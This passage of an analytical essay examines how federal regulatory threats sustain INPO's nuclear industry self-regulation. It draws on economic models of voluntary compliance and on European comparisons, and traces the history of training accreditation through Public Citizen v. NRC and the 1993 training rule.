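The NRC and INPO had two main replies to the critics. One was that confidentiality makes people candid. Taylor told Cranston that because the reports were private, utilities felt free to accept blunt criticism without becoming "defensive and argumentative". INPO officials told GAO that publishing evaluations would turn INPO into a kind of regulator. In March 1990 a federal district court accepted part of this reasoning when it ruled on Critical Mass's request for INPO's event reports. It found that the NRC would be less effective if it could not honour its promise to keep them confidential. Critical Mass appealed the ruling.

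The NRC protected the evaluation reports more simply, by making its inspectors leave them at the plant. NRC staff told GAO that the agency would have to release any report it held if the Freedom of Information Act required it, regardless of what it had agreed with INPO.

The other reply was that the NRC had given up none of its legal power. The NRC (1990) told D'Amato that it had transferred none of its responsibilities to INPO, and that utilities had to report every matter significant to safety, including any that INPO had found. This is legally correct, but the critics mostly objected to how the NRC used its power, and an agency can get into the habit of not using authority it still has.

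There is little direct evidence on how much candour depends on secrecy, and the people who most confidently say that it does have other reasons to prefer secrecy. Still, the NRC took seriously the risk that its scrutiny would discourage candour, though it had no need to. In June 1990 its secretary, Samuel Chilk (1990), in *NRC Review of INPO Reports*, passed on the Commission's decision that staff should read every INPO evaluation report, partly "to avoid future debates on this issue". Guidance had called for such reviews since 1986 but left much to the inspector's judgement. The inspection procedure that followed in August included a warning that the NRC's interest in such audits "could stifle or prevent critical self-evaluations of this type".

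The NRC faces a dilemma over whether to act on INPO's findings. If INPO finds that a plant's maintenance crews have been skipping steps in their procedures and the NRC opens a case based on that finding, the plant will be more careful about what it shows the next INPO team. Team members on loan from other utilities may also soften what they write, knowing that INPO will soon visit their own plants. The NRC would gain one enforcement case but lose some of the information that makes such cases possible. If the NRC never acts on INPO's findings, however, a manager who wants to put off an expensive correction has to worry only about whether the NRC will discover the problem independently.

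The NRC read INPO's reports, stayed out of ordinary findings and reserved the right to step in when safety was at immediate risk. This works only if plant staff believe that the NRC will hardly ever use what they tell INPO and managers believe that it might. Since NRC staff could not recall the agency ever doing so, managers had little reason to fear the reports themselves, and the threat behind an INPO finding came mainly from the NRC's own inspections. The number and quality of those inspections therefore matter to INPO as well as to the public, which is one reason to take the NRC's inspection cuts since 2025 seriously.

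## The shadow of hierarchy and when threats work

A manager who puts off fixing an expensive problem that INPO found is betting that the NRC will not discover it or will not do much about it. Companies in other industries make similar bets when they decide whether to keep a voluntary promise that the government might otherwise turn into law. Political scientists and economists have studied those decisions since the 1990s, and their work helps explain how a threat can persuade an industry to set up a body like INPO without persuading every company to obey it.

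The idea of a shadow of hierarchy goes back to Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about bargaining in "the shadow of the law". Even when a ministry and an industry seem to negotiate as equals, both know that the state can impose a decision if the talks fail, so the industry offers more than it otherwise would. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), applied the idea to European regulation, using "hierarchy" to mean legislative and executive decisions. Legislators cast a shadow when they threaten an industry with an unwelcome law unless it changes its behaviour, or offer it something if it does.

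A company's response to such a threat depends on how likely legislators are to carry it out and on what the law would contain. The government must also be able and willing to act, and its parts may disagree. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect a private rule-maker to escape public control more easily when several public bodies share that control and want different things from it. *Legislative Threats* (2006), by the legal scholar Guy Halfteck, separates explicit threats from implicit and anticipatory ones and looks at how commitments and reputation make them credible.

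In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that regulators use a pyramid of sanctions. At the wide base, the regulator tries to persuade a company to comply, and most cases should end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to fines and prosecution, and at the top it suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Persuasion works because the company knows the regulator can impose harsher sanctions.

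Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and detailed rules with automatic punishments at the top. The threat of moving up this pyramid applies to every firm in the industry, while the threat of moving up the first targets individual firms.

The middle steps of the sanctions pyramid matter as much as the top. If an agency could only close plants, nobody would expect it to do so over a late pump repair, so its threat would be useless for most of the problems INPO finds. INPO's steps, which end in suspension of membership, and the NRC's, which end in a shutdown, together make a fairly complete pyramid, as long as the NRC notices the problems that INPO could not get a utility to fix.

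### The cost of refusing

The economist Kathleen Segerson asked in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (1998) when companies would adopt food safety measures without a legal requirement, and she treated their decision as a calculation. The US Department of Agriculture had recently required food processors to adopt a system for controlling contamination that some were already using by choice.

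In her model, a company can meet a safety standard voluntarily or wait and see whether the government imposes it. If we leave out subsidies, accident losses and any effect on sales, the company volunteers when

V ≤ r × M

where V is the cost of meeting the standard voluntarily, M is the cost of meeting it under a mandatory rule, and r is the probability that the government will impose the rule if the company does nothing. V should be no higher than M because a company acting voluntarily can choose the cheapest method and avoids some of the cost of dealing with regulators.

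Suppose a rule would cost a company $30 million and the equivalent voluntary standard would cost $12 million. If the company thinks the rule has a 50% chance of being imposed, waiting has an expected cost of $15 million, so it accepts the standard. If it thinks the chance is 30%, waiting has an expected cost of only $9 million, so it refuses. At these costs, the company accepts the standard only if it thinks the government is more than 40% likely to impose the rule.

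Segerson assumes that the voluntary measures are as effective as the rule would be, so a company cannot use a weaker promise to keep the government away. In practice, companies often can. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection*, model a regulator and a polluting company bargaining over how much pollution the company will cut. They show that the two can always find an agreement that suits both, but that the size of the cut depends on the probability of legislation. A voluntary agreement is therefore little evidence of a strong threat, because the two sides can agree even when regulation is unlikely, though the company may then have to do very little.

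Segerson's full model also includes what the company would lose in an accident. With this added, and still ignoring subsidies and sales, the condition becomes

V ≤ r × M + (1 − r) × (p − q) × L

where L is the company's loss from an accident, p is the probability of an accident without the standard and q is the probability with it. The avoided loss counts only if no rule arrives, because a rule would have reduced the risk anyway.

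Suppose an accident would cost the company $1 billion, and meeting the standard would cost $12 million and cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. The lower accident risk is worth $10 million and avoiding a 0.3 probability of regulation is worth $9 million, so neither alone justifies the cost. Together they are worth $16 million ($9 million plus 70% of $10 million), so the company accepts the standard.

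This supports the view that both federal power and pressure within the industry sustain INPO. It also shows why executives' own explanations can mislead. A chief executive may sincerely say that the company follows INPO's advice because it is good for business, yet the company might stop following the more expensive advice if the NRC disappeared.

Companies can also change the probability of regulation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models this probability as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby, and finds that an agreement that leaves society better off still emerges. But the model assumes that the threatened rule is a limit on pollution and that both sides are organised. In the example above, if spending $2 million on lobbying cut the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.3, the company's expected cost would be $11 million,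 less than the cost of meeting the standard.

A company can also lower the probability of regulation by doing some of what the public wants. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* argues that organising and campaigning for a law takes consumers effort, so if companies do enough voluntarily, the remaining benefit of a law may not be worth that effort. The paper tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less. Membership is an imperfect measure, though, because a state with many conservationists also has more customers, neighbours and local reporters who care about pollution, and companies may have been responding to them.

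### Free riding

So far the example has had one company deciding alone. A general threat applies to many companies, and each controls only a small part of what the government reacts to. Suppose 60 companies have promised to meet the $12 million standard to head off the $30 million rule, and one of them quietly does nothing. If this raises the probability of the rule by 0.01, the company's expected loss is $0.3 million and it saves $12 million. Every other company can make the same calculation, and if enough of them act on it, the scheme fails and the government imposes the rule they all wanted to avoid.

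Joining a scheme is much cheaper than obeying it. INPO's first budget was $11 million, or around $170,000 for each of the 64 or so eligible utilities if shared equally. A utility would have had reason to pay that even if refusing raised the probability of a $30 million rule by only one percentage point. Other utilities could also easily see whether it had paid, and a presidential commission was at work in Washington. A utility deciding several years later whether to spend $12 million on a confidential finding faced a much larger bill, its peers could not easily see its choice, and the commission was no longer at work.

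Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that free riding does not always ruin a scheme. In their simplest example, two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the companies do not manage it themselves. If both take part, each cuts to 8 units. If only one does, it has to cut to 6. Their profits, after any tax, are:

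| | Company B takes part | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company A takes part | A: $96, B: $96 | A: $84, B: $100 |
| Company A does not | A: $100, B: $84 | A: $64, B: $64 |

If B takes part, A does better by staying out. If B stays out, A does better by taking part, because it then earns $84 rather than paying the tax and earning $64. In the stable result, one company makes the whole cut and the other makes none. The regulator still meets its target, but the cut costs the two companies $16 in total, when sharing it would have cost $8. Dawson and Segerson found the same pattern in a more general model with many companies, where some take part, others free-ride and the industry still meets the target.

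Their result depends on two conditions that nuclear safety does not meet. First, the participating company must be decisive, so that the tax certainly follows if it stops taking part. Few members of a 60-company scheme would believe this about themselves. Second, one company's effort must be able to replace another's. A factory can cut its emissions further to make up for one that has not, but running a reactor well in Illinois does not make a badly run one in Pennsylvania safer. A safety body therefore needs nearly every company to take part, including those with the most to gain from staying out.

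One accident at a nuclear utility could bring new rules for every utility, but a manager who postpones a repair usually doesn't expect the delay to cause an accident. From the manager's point of view, postponing the repair therefore barely changes the probability of new rules, even if it does lead to an accident.

A targeted threat changes the calculation. Suppose the regulator may keep this particular plant shut for several months, at a cost of $200 million, and ignoring the finding raises the probability of this by 0.1. The expected loss is $20 million, so the $12 million correction is cheaper, as it would be for any increase above 0.06. The general threat of a $30 million rule would have the same effect only if one company's defection raised the probability of the rule by more than 0.4. The number of other companies does not affect the targeted threat, because their good conduct would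 not keep this plant open.

A scheme needs some penalty that falls on the company at fault, but the penalty does not have to come from government. The utilities' shared insurer can charge that company higher premiums, and its leader can be embarrassed in front of other chief executives. Many voluntary schemes have no insurer or annual ranking, so a regulator may be the only body that can impose a penalty.

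Governments can also offer benefits to individual companies that cooperate. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried both approaches, as Innes and Sam (2008) describe. Its 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, but the agency called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining would bring no relief from inspections and staying out would bring no extra attention. A later programme, Performance Track, gave members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Only members got these benefits, so a company could not free-ride on the others. The NRC offered a similar benefit when it chose not to cite minor violations that INPO found and the utility corrected.

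### Agreements that outlast the threat

Germany relied on voluntary environmental agreements more than almost any other country in the European Union. In *From government towards governance*, Wurzel, Zito and Jordan (2013) report from about a decade of interviews with officials and companies that companies were often very reluctant to cooperate voluntarily on ambitious measures. Most agreements came about in the shadow of the law, and more often than not a company or industry offered one to pre-empt legislation. The ministries responsible for the environment generally wanted regulation, while the Economics Ministry often preferred voluntary agreements, and officials on the two sides often saw each other as "natural enemies". An industry could therefore reasonably hope that the Economics Ministry would protect it.

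These agreements show that a threat can get companies to negotiate, but signing an agreement is easy. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) compares what happened after two European industries, paper and the plastic PVC, adopted their own environmental commitments. The PVC companies faced possible new legislation, and the paper companies faced possible stricter legislation. In both industries, the threat prompted the companies to regulate themselves. Campaigns by environmental groups had a significant effect only on PVC.

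Once the agreements had headed off the legislation, the pressure on the companies faded. The European Commission did not monitor them strictly, impose sanctions or give the agreements formal recognition. The threat of a law was also less believable because the Commission's departments disagreed: the environment department would have preferred a law, while the enterprise department favoured self-regulation. Self-regulation was ineffective in the plastics industry but worked better in the paper industry, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to the paper industry's stronger market incentives.

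This fits the calculation above quite well. The threat of legislation was strong while the companies were deciding whether to sign, but it had weakened by the time they were deciding whether to spend money on keeping their word. With the threat gone, each industry did about as much as the market rewarded. However, the comparison covers only two industries, and they differed in more than their markets. The Commission also let the pressure drop in both, so the comparison cannot show how much better the plastics companies would have done under continued pressure.

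Pressure was more sustained in the Florence Energy Forum, where European regulators and energy companies work out rules for the electricity market. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the Commission never withdrew its threat to act and used it to push the participants past deadlocks. The forum produced workable guidelines but had less success deciding who would bear the costs. So even a lasting threat of legislation may not be enough when companies' interests conflict.

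US nuclear regulation has an advantage over the European cases. The European Commission could not pass a law against the paper or plastics companies by itself, but the NRC can order a plant to stay shut under powers Congress has already given it. That threat can last as long as the NRC inspects the plant and is willing to act.

### A threat that may have broken up an agreement

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a case where self-regulation seems to have fared worse under a stronger and more credible threat, even though such a threat should help more if threats help at all.

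In the early 1990s, companies moved freight around Europe in many incompatible containers. The international shipping container did not fit European pallets well and wasted space. Different parts of the transport industry also had different needs. Road hauliers wanted light containers and did not need to stack them, while barge operators needed containers they could stack. Deep-sea shipping lines wanted taller containers but not wider ones, because the frames in their ships were built to the international width. A group of companies specialising in combined road and rail transport began meeting in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. In May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on the dimensions of two new containers. The design could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container.

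In 2003 the European Commission proposed recognising the design as an official European standard. Companies could have kept using other containers, but the Commission hinted that it might later reward those that adopted the new one or penalise those that did not. It refused to explain how, and rumours spread of tax incentives and a ban on older containers. Meyer, who interviewed 18 people with knowledge of the process, found that the industry took the threat very seriously because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on the industry.

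Companies that had ignored the committee now joined it to change or stop the standard. The consensus broke down and CEN never held a vote. Opponents also lobbied politicians, which was cheaper than sending engineers to technical meetings. Barge operators argued that the wider containers would cut many barges' capacity by a quarter. The shipping lines persuaded the European Parliament to narrow the container to fit their ships, which made it unsuitable for pallets. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008.

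Meyer draws two lessons from this. Companies sometimes want regulation, because a law that favours their own technology can hurt their competitors. Private agreements are often possible only because a small group with similar interests makes them while everyone else stays away. A serious threat of regulation gives the others a reason to take part, and it moves the argument into legislatures, where they have more chances to block agreement.

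The case is good evidence that a threat can fail even when the industry believes it, but weaker evidence that the threat destroyed the standard. The committee had still not finished its work when the Commission made its proposal, six years after the preliminary agreement. The Commission also needed the Council and the Parliament to carry out the threat, and opponents defeated it there. Companies may have believed the threat at first and then discovered that they could remove it, in which case it failed because it lost credibility.

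Container standards also divide an industry in a way INPO's work mostly does not. Whichever width the committee chose, some companies would have to replace equipment that their competitors could keep. Utilities' interests were more closely aligned after Three Mile Island, since each gained if the others' plants became safer and none could expect to profit from a rival's accident. Meyer's argument still suggests a danger in tying INPO more closely to the law. If the NRC had proposed turning INPO's performance objectives into regulations, every utility would have had a reason to send lawyers to the meetings where INPO wrote them.

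### The proposal for offshore oil

The Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 put the oil industry in much the same position as the nuclear industry in 1979. A presidential commission was investigating, tougher regulation was a real prospect, and nuclear executives were available to recommend the solution their own industry had adopted. Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, wanted a body like INPO with a strong federal regulator behind it.

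Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, published that August, repeated the industry's explanation of INPO's success, which gives federal authority no role. Michael Morris was the chairman of American Electric Power, which owned the Cook nuclear plant in Michigan and dozens of other power stations. He said he always knew what was going on at Cook's two reactors, but "less so" at two coal-fired units at Conesville in Ohio.

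Morris's observation is useful because he ran both kinds of plant. He said he returned calls from INPO's chief executive immediately, which shows that INPO's pressure reached the top of the company. But the NRC also regulated Cook, and a serious accident there would have cost the company far more than one at Conesville. His account therefore cannot show whether he would have called back as quickly if INPO had been the only body that could make trouble for him.

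An offshore body would also have had to deal with competition. Oil companies bid against each other for drilling rights, and a company that finds a cheaper way to drill a difficult well has a reason to keep it secret. Companies might agree to share accounts of accidents and near misses but still refuse to let a competitor's engineers inspect a rig. Morris thought that a strong self-regulatory organisation would have spread lessons about well pressure and drilling practices before the accident. Marvin Fertel, the president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's policy organisation, accepted that competitive issues vary between industries but thought that parts of the model could transfer.

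By the calculations above, the months after the spill were a good time to found such a body, because the probability of new regulation was high and the cost of joining was low. The harder problem would have come a few years later, when the public had stopped paying attention and an inspection team told one company to stop drilling and replace an expensive piece of equipment. Reilly's condition addresses that problem, because a federal regulator that could act against that company's rig would give it a reason to comply even if Congress had lost interest in the rest of the industry.

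## Training accreditation after the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982

In January 1983, nearly four years after Three Mile Island, Congress ordered the NRC to regulate training at nuclear plants, where INPO was already building an accreditation scheme. The NRC waited ten years to issue a rule while utilities put their programmes through INPO's scheme, and the rule left accredited programmes unchanged. The episode is useful for studying the effect of a general threat because Congress set a deadline and the NRC counted the programmes that won accreditation.

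### Plans that came before the Act

INPO planned to accredit training well before Congress took an interest. The NRC's *Training and Qualification*, an undated staff history, quotes an NRC task force that wrote in 1979: "We have been told that INPO will: Accredit training programs". In December 1981 the Department of Energy told Congress that INPO's programme could adequately train operators and their supervisors. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board held its first formal meeting in August 1983 and accredited five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant. The Act was then only seven months old, very little time to design such a scheme and take a plant through it.

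Section 306 of the Act was the work of Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut. It directed the NRC to issue, within twelve months, "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on the training and qualifications of operators, supervisors, technicians and other operating staff. Whichever the NRC chose had to "establish ... instructional requirements" for the utilities' training programmes. Because the section allowed "guidance" but called for "requirements", it left unclear whether advice would be enough.

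Haste may explain some of the awkward wording of section 306. Congress added it on the last day of its session, too late for a committee to consider it, and the bill's managers in the two houses negotiated the text between them, according to a footnote in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990), the appeals court ruling that eventually settled what the section meant. The footnote does not mention any industry involvement. Utilities had far more influence over what the NRC later did with the section.

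### The staff's rule and the industry's objections

On 13 February 1984, five weeks after the NRC's deadline, its staff sent the Commission a proposed rule based on the "systems approach to training", which the Department of Defense had already used with success. To train an electrician under this approach, a utility lists the tasks that the plant's electricians perform, decides what a trainee should be able to do after the course, builds the course around that, and tests the trainee. It then watches how the electrician performs in the plant and revises the course accordingly. Under the proposed rule, utilities would work out their own training needs, and the NRC would judge whether their programmes were suitable and effective, without specifying courses or hours of instruction.

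The industry objected to the rule, even though it was not the kind that the Kemeny Commission had complained about and, like INPO's own scheme, it relied on training built around job performance. Later that month Eugene Wilkinson, who was about to retire as INPO's president, asked the commissioners to wait until the industry could draft its own proposals. He said that if they went ahead, most of the work on accreditation would stop and the rule would "end the march to excellence". An official of the Nuclear Utility Management and Human Resources Committee (NUMARC), which the utilities had just formed, said a rule would "destroy industry initiative" because utilities would settle for meeting it. Industry representatives accepted that the Act required the NRC to do something, but thought guidelines or a policy statement would be enough.

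Part of Wilkinson's argument is plausible. Utilities had spent heavily on preparing for INPO's reviewers, and a second set of criteria from the NRC could have forced some of them to start over. But INPO and the NRC hardly disagreed about how to train people. The dispute was mostly about who would be in charge of checking the training, and there INPO was defending its own position as well as safety.

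Accounts of the Commission's June 1984 decision conflict. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, the commissioners voted 3–2 to have the staff write a policy statement instead of a rule, with Victor Gilinsky among the dissenters. According to the NRC's history, the dissenters wanted the policy statement. Gilinsky's words fit the first account better. Writing about a related matter, how much operating experience each shift should have, he accused the industry of "pressuring the Commission to accept a feeble approach" and concluded that it was "not yet capable of policing its members".

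Accreditation had barely begun, so that is not evidence that it was failing. But five programmes at one willing company showed little about whether INPO could get every utility to do the same, and Gilinsky was right that this was its main difficulty.

### The bargain of 1985

By the end of 1984 NUMARC had promised that every plant fuelled before 1985 would have ten training programmes ready for accreditation by the end of 1986. These programmes covered control room operators and their supervisors, electricians, mechanics, chemistry and radiation protection technicians, and several other groups.

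In January 1985 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced Senate Bill 16, which proposed a National Academy for Nuclear Safety to train the staff of civilian nuclear plants. The academy would have taken over some of the training that the NRC's proposed rule would have left to the utilities. Congress never created it, but the bill showed that Congress might legislate on training again after section 306.

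The Commission approved a policy statement by five votes to none on 7 February 1985 (Chilk, 1985, *Staff Requirements*) and published it in March. In the statement, it endorsed INPO's accreditation scheme and agreed to write no new training rules for at least two years. The NRC would hold off only "as long as the industry programs produce the desired results", and would review its position after two years. In the meantime, it would recommend a member for each Accrediting Board, send staff to observe the Board and INPO's visiting teams, and continue to examine operators itself.

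The Commission also offered leniency to individual utilities. Inspectors would generally not cite a utility for non-wilful training violations if it was making reasonable efforts on the INPO programmes and corrected the violations promptly. A utility that did nothing could still benefit from the delay in rule-making that other utilities' efforts had earned, but it could not claim this leniency.

In September 1985 INPO set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training to run accreditation. The name was close to the one in Moynihan's bill, which may be a coincidence. Within about five months, 131 programmes at 31 sites had been accredited, some of them before the academy existed. The commissioners were impressed but worried about the programmes still to come. Zack Pate, INPO's new president, committed INPO to tight deadlines and said that it would publicly name any utility that missed them,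 which would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

Pate was promising to name the late utilities publicly, even though INPO refused to publicize its evaluations. Perhaps he thought private pressure would not move the slowest companies in time, or perhaps he wanted to reassure the commissioners. Either way, his threat singled out the late utilities, which the prospect of a federal rule could not do because a rule would have applied to every utility.

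The industry met its target. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, reported to the commissioners in *The 2-Year Evaluation on Implementation of the Commission Policy Statement on Training* (1987) that all 610 programmes, ten at each of 61 sites, had been ready by 31 December 1986. "Ready" meant that INPO had accepted the utility's evaluation of its own programme. By the following spring the Accrediting Board had approved 369 of them and deferred a decision only twice. It had based some approvals on utilities' promises to develop the training further, and INPO tracked whether they kept those promises.

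The evidence that training had improved is more mixed. Stello's staff reported better-staffed training departments, new facilities and more attention from management. They reviewed 20 accredited programmes in detail, and in 18 of them the utility had systematically defined the job's tasks. But only two programmes had used that analysis to work out what continuing training people needed. Inspectors also kept finding weaknesses at both accredited and non-accredited plants, for example in how well staff knew procedures or understood design changes.

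The NRC's licensing examinations showed no statistically significant difference between candidates from accredited and non-accredited plants. In fiscal year 1985, 86% of candidates from accredited boiling-water plants passed the written paper, compared with 77% from the others. At pressurised-water plants the accredited group did worse, at 84% compared with 90%. Stello's staff pointed out that many non-accredited plants won accreditation soon after the examination, and that some candidates at accredited plants had trained before their programme was approved. These objections are fair, so the results cannot show much either way. The accreditation figures are therefore good evidence that utilities did what they had promised, but much weaker evidence that their operators became better at their jobs.

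### How much the threat explains

The dates suggest that the threat of federal regulation mattered. The Board had accredited five programmes by August 1983, and 610 were ready a little over three years later. The industry's deadline fell less than three months before the NRC's two-year reprieve ran out, and the NRC wrote the industry's pledge into the same document as the reprieve. It seems unlikely that 61 sites would have finished by that date without the threat.

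Without the threat of NRC training rules under section 306, utilities would probably still have had their programmes accredited, but later. INPO already planned to accredit them, and the Kemeny Commission's criticism of operator training would have embarrassed the industry anyway. Accreditation would also have started slowly and sped up without the threat, as INPO trained its teams and utilities copied the early plants. Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*, one utility's own account, adds that INPO required its members to seek accreditation. Every US plant faced both INPO and the NRC, so we can't say how much time the threat saved. It most likely set the timetable for something the industry would have done anyway, and perhaps kept some reluctant utilities from dropping out.

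The bargain also worked better than the European agreements on paper and plastics, where the authorities stopped paying attention once companies had signed. The NRC set a date for a review, sent observers and counted the results. The policy statement made it easy to detect whether the industry had broken its promise, although it did not make that promise legally binding.

The utilities' behaviour once the threat had passed would be a better test, but a training rule seemed unlikely for only about two months, which is far too short to show whether they would have kept up the effort without one. In 1987 the NRC refused a petition from Public Citizen for a binding rule. In November 1988 it decided that accreditation was working and reissued the policy statement with small changes, this time without promising to reconsider after a trial period. Public Citizen was in court again by January 1989.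 As far as the NRC could tell, the utilities did not relax their efforts, since it reported in 1993 that every licensed plant was maintaining accredited programmes.

### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen's first lawsuit failed in 1988, when the D.C. Circuit held that the group was too late to challenge the NRC's 1985 policy statement and too early to challenge the refusal of its petition. The NRC then reopened the question by reissuing the statement. Public Citizen sued again within the 60 days allowed, and in April 1990 the court ruled in its favour.

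The NRC relied on the phrase "or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance". It argued that Congress had offered two options and that guidance ordinarily means advice, so the second option would mean nothing if the NRC had to issue binding rules in any case. It also argued that the policy statement amounted to a requirement in practice, because utilities knew which five elements the NRC considered essential to a training programme, and knew that it monitored their training and could issue orders if it found deficiencies.

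Public Citizen relied on the next sentence, in which Congress told the NRC to "establish ... instructional requirements". The court found this the clearer of the two phrases. Chief Judge Patricia Wald wrote that "regulatory guidance" could mean either advice or binding instructions, but that a requirement is mandatory and Congress regularly used "establish requirements" in that sense. The court read the unclear term in light of the clear one and concluded that the guidance had to be binding, whatever form it took. Weicker had also told the Senate that he wanted "firm regulations".

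The NRC's lawyer weakened its second argument by conceding that the agency could not penalise a utility simply for ignoring the policy statement. The NRC would first have to show that the plant was unsafe under some other law or rule. Wald wrote that perhaps every utility followed the statement voluntarily, but that to call this a requirement was "to mock the word".

The NRC and the industry also told the court that a mandatory rule would make plants less safe, because utilities would stop trying to do better than it required. NUMARC had made the same argument in 1984. The judges declined to consider whether it was right, because Congress had chosen its method and anyone who disagreed would have to persuade Congress to change it.

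Four other judges of the same court thought the panel's reading left the law's words about guidance with no effect. They still saw no need to rehear the case, partly because they believed the NRC could write "regulations" that kept most of the flexibility it wanted. In its brief to the Supreme Court, *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc. v. Public Citizen* (1990), the Justice Department said the ruling was wrong but explained that the NRC had not appealed because it expected to do what those four judges suggested. NUMARC, by then under a slightly different name, had appealed without the NRC. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1990.

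### A rule written around INPO

In April 1991 the NRC's staff drafted a rule that set out training requirements in some detail. All the commissioners rejected it, calling it "highly prescriptive" and fearing that it would disrupt training programmes that were already successful. They told the staff to require only that utilities use the systems approach, and to cover the same jobs as INPO's scheme.

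The NRC approved the final version in the spring of 1993 as section 50.120 of its regulations. *Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993), the package sent for publication, contains the text. The rule applies to nine groups of workers, including electricians, chemistry technicians and shift supervisors. The NRC renamed one group to match the title INPO was using. Control room operators stayed under separate, older rules, and the NRC continued to license them individually. Nearly all of the 30 comments on the proposal came from people in the industry, and most called the rule unnecessary. The NRC expected no change to accredited programmes and no added cost for the plants that had them.

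The utilities therefore helped shape how the Commission carried out Section 306. The 1985 statement adopted much of what the industry had asked for, and the 1993 rule copied what the industry had built in the meantime. Utilities could see early on that most commissioners were sympathetic. In the bargaining models, companies concede little when they doubt a rule is coming, yet the utilities did a great deal of work. Either they took Congress more seriously than they took the Commission, or they wanted most of this training for their own reasons.

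Accreditation continued under the rule, contrary to Wilkinson's prediction. But this is a weak test of the prediction, because by 1993 the NRC had a complete set of accredited programmes as examples and could tell utilities to keep doing what they were doing. In February 1984 the only examples were Oconee's five programmes, and the NRC would have had to write its own criteria and train its own reviewers. A rule then could have caused more of the disruption he feared, though the staff's proposal was flexible enough that it might have done little harm.

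The new rule did, however, make a difference for a utility outside the scheme. Before 1993, the NRC had to prove under some other provision that poor training made a plant unsafe. Under the rule, a utility without a systematic training programme was breaking a federal regulation, and the NRC could act on that alone. The court case, which the industry had fought for years, gave INPO's scheme a firmer legal backstop than the industry had wanted.

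### Losing accreditation

Accreditation is an accepted way of complying with the rule, but a plant may instead show directly that its training follows the systems approach. The NRC inspects programmes that have no accreditation. Losing accreditation is therefore not automatically a breach. The Accrediting Board judges programmes against what the NRC calls a "standard of excellence", which is higher than the legal minimum.

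The Board might put a plant's maintenance training on probation for falling short of INPO's objectives, for example because its instructors rarely use lessons from recent equipment failures. The plant may still be meeting the NRC's requirements to analyse its jobs, test its trainees and revise its courses.

According to an NRC staff history, when a training program is put on probation, an NRC inspector reads INPO's accreditation report at the site and discusses the concerns with the utility and with NRC headquarters. If the concerns do not affect safety or compliance, the NRC may do nothing more. If they do, it can ask the utility to justify continued operation, re-examine operators or schedule an inspection. It normally waits until probation is over before inspecting, so that the utility has time to resolve the problems with INPO first. The inspectors then check whether the training meets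 federal rules, not whether the utility has done what the Board asked.

The public learns little from this process. The inspection report records that the NRC read INPO's report and describes any significant safety issues, but it does not give the accreditation status of the plant's programmes. The critics' objections to INPO's secrecy around 1990 would apply here too. The process also falls far short of Pate's promise to name the utilities that fell behind.

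Withdrawal of accreditation is more serious. The NRC asks the utility to report the circumstances and assesses what they mean for safety. If the utility has stopped following the systems approach, or there is a significant safety issue, the NRC inspects immediately and can then obtain written commitments from the utility or issue orders. But if the plant still complies with the regulations, the NRC may again take no further action.

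Much therefore depends on whether the Board is willing to impose probation or withdrawal. The NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) describes six Board meetings that its staff watched in 2003. The staff thought the members well prepared and sceptical of flattering reports. At one meeting, however, before the plant's representatives came in, members asked INPO's staff what harm probation would do to the plant. The NRC raised this with INPO so that such worries would not affect the Board's decisions. The question suggests that the members thought probation would harm the plant and might therefore hesitate to impose it.

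The Board's judgement matters more because the NRC relies on it. In 2003 the agency monitored accreditation instead of routinely inspecting training programmes, and it carried out no special inspections prompted by signs of poor training. It looked at the continuing training of control room operators more than 35 times that year. At one plant it found that a marking error had let operators who had failed a written examination return to the reactor's controls. The NRC still checked operators itself, but it depended largely on the Board to notice when training programmes for other workers were getting worse.

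That arrangement was still in place two decades later. Keith Miller's *Summary of the 2023 Annual United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission/Institute of Nuclear* (2023), an account of a meeting between the two bodies, reports that NRC observers had attended most of the Board's recent remote meetings and that the agency would inspect training programmes only when it had cause. INPO was about to replace its single accreditation visits with several smaller ones spread over the cycle.

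Losing accreditation does not by itself shut down a plant, because the plant runs under a federal licence that INPO cannot revoke.

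## The operating licence as the last sanction

The NRC can revoke a plant's operating licence, or order a reactor to shut down without revoking it. But it has hardly ever shut down a running plant. In 1997 GAO reported that the agency had done so "only once in its history", at Peach Bottom in 1987. The explanation that INPO's authority comes from federal regulation depends on managers fearing the NRC, and it is not obvious why they would fear a penalty used so rarely.

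### The steps below a shutdown

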